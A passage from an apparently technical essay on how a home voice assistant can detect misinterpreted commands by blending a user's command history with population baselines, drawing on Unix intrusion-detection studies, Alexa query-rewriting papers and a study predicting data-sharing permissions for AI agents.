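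An assistant also has to judge a single command, often before the next one arrives, whereas the main Unix results come from judging a hundred commands at a time. In a preliminary test with blocks of ten, Maxion and Townsend detected 50.4 per cent of intruders' blocks with 2.1 per cent false alarms. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy compared with blocks of a hundred, but they published no results for single commands, which would provide much less evidence.

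The error analysis is more useful here than the detection rates. The most successful intruder went undetected in 67 per cent of blocks, and about 70 per cent of that person's history consisted of sequences shared by at least ten users. People with close to average habits were the easiest to impersonate. Three commands made up 99.6 per cent of one user's history, and nobody managed to impersonate that user.

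An interpreter that turns unclear requests into popular commands behaves like that successful intruder. A personalised check would miss many of its mistakes for someone with average habits, because that person probably gives the popular commands too. It should catch more of them for people with distinctive habits, whose requests a typicality check also wrongly flags most often.

When a person gives a command for the first time, its popularity among other users makes it less suspicious under the uniqueness score but more suspicious under naive Bayes with both profiles, where it suggests that somebody else is typing. When checking for misunderstandings, the effect of popularity depends on the kind of mistakes the interpreter makes. If it tends to misread requests as popular commands, a sudden "turn off all lights" is worth confirming with the user. If its mistakes are mostly strange commands,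 a popular new command is more likely to mean that the person has started doing what other users do.

### Personal data in Alexa and in permission systems

Amazon's researchers have described both general and personal ways of correcting requests to Alexa. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, a 2019 paper, gives the example of a customer whose request for the band Imagine Dragons comes out as "maj and dragons". Alexa can't find that name, and the customer may repeat "play imagine dragons" more clearly, ask for pop music or give up. The paper proposes rewriting the failed request into one that Alexa can carry out. A general correction suits this case because anyone whose request comes out that way probably wants the same band.

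Other corrections depend on the home. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020) combines the recogniser's candidate transcriptions with "memories" of what the user has said before. If the transcript reads "set the landry room to white" and the user once said "set the laundry room to yellow", the model can correct the room and keep the new colour. A simpler method that retrieves a whole past request could make this correction only if "set the laundry room to white" were already in the memory. The more flexible model performed better and identified the user's intent far more accurately. Both methods use personal memories, so the comparison doesn't show how much those memories add to a general correction.

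*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct comparison. The researchers studied whether an assistant could predict which personal data a user would let an AI agent share. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, participants chose whether to share it always, share it once, refuse once or never share it. The researchers tried to predict 7,563 "always" and "never" decisions made by 181 of the participants.

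The personal method gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, along with details such as age range and attitude to privacy. The crowd-based method, collaborative filtering, looked for participants who had made similar decisions and used their answers. A third method combined the two. The last row of the table is calculated from the number of "always" decisions, for comparison:

| Method | Correct predictions | Data people refused to share that the method would share |
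|---|---|---|
| Crowd-based | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Personal | 84.4% | 17.9% |
| Combined | 85.1% | 15.2% |
| Combined, with past decisions on 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| Combined, with no past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| Sharing everything | 69.3% | 100% |

The top three are nearly equal, differing by about as much as results vary between test runs. Past decisions on one to four requests had a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. With no history, the system was slightly less accurate than one that shares everything, but it would have protected far more of the data people wanted to keep private.

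A population baseline may still be less useful than a personal history. Collaborative filtering is already partly personal, because it needs some of a person's own decisions to find similar people. A plain population baseline would treat everyone alike, which works badly where people disagree. Nearly everyone made the same choice about their music listening history, but people split almost evenly over account credentials, so other people's choices were least informative about some of the most sensitive data.

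Crowd data can also mislead. The combined method tended to follow crowd-based recommendations even when they were wrong. The crowd-based recommendations were right 89.5 per cent of the time for the fifth of users whose decisions were hardest to predict, compared with 99.5 per cent for the easiest fifth. Personal data are also limited, because people are not always consistent. One participant shared freely in travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse in finance, shopping and social ones, and the system predicted that person's decisions correctly only 49 per cent of the time.

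Predicting consent is a different task from detecting a misinterpretation. A person might be happy for an agent to share their calendar without having asked it to, and an instruction-match check covers that case. The participants also judged imaginary scenarios, in which a wrong choice had no consequences for them.

### Combining the two baselines

The formula that blended figures for a particular time of day with overall ones also works for a person. The estimated share of command *c* for user *u* is

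*p*(*c*|*u*) = (*n*(*c*,*u*) + *m* · *p*(*c*)) / (*n*(*u*) + *m*),

where *n*(*c*,*u*) is how often the person has given the command and *n*(*u*) is the total number of commands they have given. As before, *m* sets the weight of the population share *p*(*c*). Suppose *m* is 50, a command has a population share of 0.1 per cent, and the person has given it 6 times in 200 commands. The estimate is 6.05/250, or 2.4 per cent. For someone with no history it is 0.05/50, which is just the population share of 0.1 per cent.

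| Commands given so far | Estimate if 3% of them were this command | Estimate if none were |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 2,000 | 2.9% | 0.002% |

*Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities* (DuMouchel, 1999) used this kind of blend for the Unix users and estimated the population's weight from the data. The weight should be smaller when people differ more from one another, because the average then predicts each person's behaviour less well. The estimate was 106.6, so a person's first 107 commands counted about as much as the whole population. After the 5,000 commands in each user's history, the population's share of the blend was down to 2 per cent. A home assistant would need its own estimate, since households may differ from each other more or less than programmers do.

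DuMouchel also allowed for commands that some people never use. The longer a person goes without using such a command, the more likely they never will, so his estimate falls faster than the simple formula's. This faster fall suits a private script that only its author runs, but it is riskier for a home assistant, where someone may not need "call an ambulance" for ten years.

*Adaptive command predictor and method for a natural language dialog system*, a patent filed in 1999 and granted in 2003, combines population and personal data inside the interpreter, before any check runs. The predictor uses the last two commands and the current device to predict the next command. After writing an email, for example, people usually send or save it. New users start with a model built from many people's commands. The system then adds a personal model with a small weight, such as 0.01, which grows as the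 user's history does. A personalised check based on the same history would count it twice, because the interpreter has already used it.

A single blended estimate also doesn't show how much of it came from the population share and how much from the user's own history. If a newcomer asks for something with a population share of 0.1 per cent, the estimate is 0.1 per cent. If someone has given 2,000 commands but never "turn off all lights", which has a population share of 4 per cent, the estimate for that command is 2/2,050, again about 0.1 per cent. The assistant should check with the newcomer only if a mistake would do harm, but in the second case it should look for a similar-sounding request in the user's history. It therefore needs to keep the personal and population figures as well as the blend.

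### The costs of a personal history

New users get little from a personalised check at first. At ten commands a day, a person needs 20 days to build up a history of 200 commands. The permission study suggests that even a few decisions can help, but no history helps with something a person does once a year, such as filing a tax return. For those requests, the imperfect population baseline is the only baseline available.

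A shared device mixes several people's command histories. Suppose an adult gives 900 of a household's 1,000 commands and a child gives the other 100, including five requests for the same audiobook. That request is 5 per cent of the child's commands but only 0.5 per cent of the household's. Recognising each speaker's voice solves this problem, but if the assistant misidentifies the speaker, it compares the command with the wrong person's habits. Guests have no history, so the assistant should judge their commands by the population baseline rather than their hosts' habits.

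Users' habits also change, which caused most of the false alarms in Maxion and Townsend's second experiment. Four of the 50 users accounted for 60 per cent of the false alarms. One of the four had started using commands that were common among the other users, so a method that also profiled those users kept attributing the commands to somebody else. In the original test, updating the profiles reduced the false-alarm rate from 4.6 to 1.3 per cent, while detection fell only from 66.2 to 61.5 per cent.

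A long history makes a check slower to adapt to a new habit. Suppose a check flags commands with a blended estimate below 0.5 per cent, *m* is 50, and a person who gives ten commands a day starts asking for the greenhouse to be heated every morning. Hardly anyone else asks for this, so the population share adds almost nothing to the estimate. If the person is new, the check flags the request only on the first morning. If they already have 2,000 commands on record, it flags the request on the first eleven mornings. Reducing the weight of old commands would help, but how quickly to reduce it depends on the product. DuMouchel halved the weight after every 5,000 commands. Most of the Unix users entered that many in a few days or weeks, but a person giving ten a day would need 500 days.

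Updating can also add mistakes to the history. To avoid this, Schonlau and colleagues kept suspicious blocks out of the profiles. With the compression method, this meant that only low-scoring blocks entered the history, so the threshold gradually fell until ordinary variation was flagged as an intrusion. An assistant can avoid the same problem by adding flagged commands to the history once the user has confirmed them.

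A confirmation isn't always reliable either. Wu and colleagues found that participants who wrongly believed an agent needed a piece of data shared it 78 per cent of the time. An assistant that learned from these decisions would treat oversharing as a preference.

A detailed history is also sensitive because it can reveal when someone sleeps, whom they pay and when the house is empty. A spoken question such as "You don't normally call this number, are you sure?" could expose a secret to anyone in the room. Bender and colleagues propose that users opt in and can have their data deleted, but their system may also store voiceprints and camera video to identify speakers. The blending formula needs much less data. An assistant could keep the personal counts on the device and download the population shares, so the company never receives the history. If the user deletes the counts, the check uses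 only the population baseline and again flags requests that are rare among other people.

Perhaps the most serious danger is that the assistant treats a person's habits as limits on what they can ask for. The command-predictor patent presents it as an advantage that the system may drop commands a user never gives, since a shorter list makes the others easier to recognise. But the user may later need one of the dropped commands, such as unlocking the back door during a kitchen fire. The interpreter will then have to choose a different command, which a personalised check will accept as normal. It is safer to keep every command available and, when a user has never given one before, to do no more than ask them about it.
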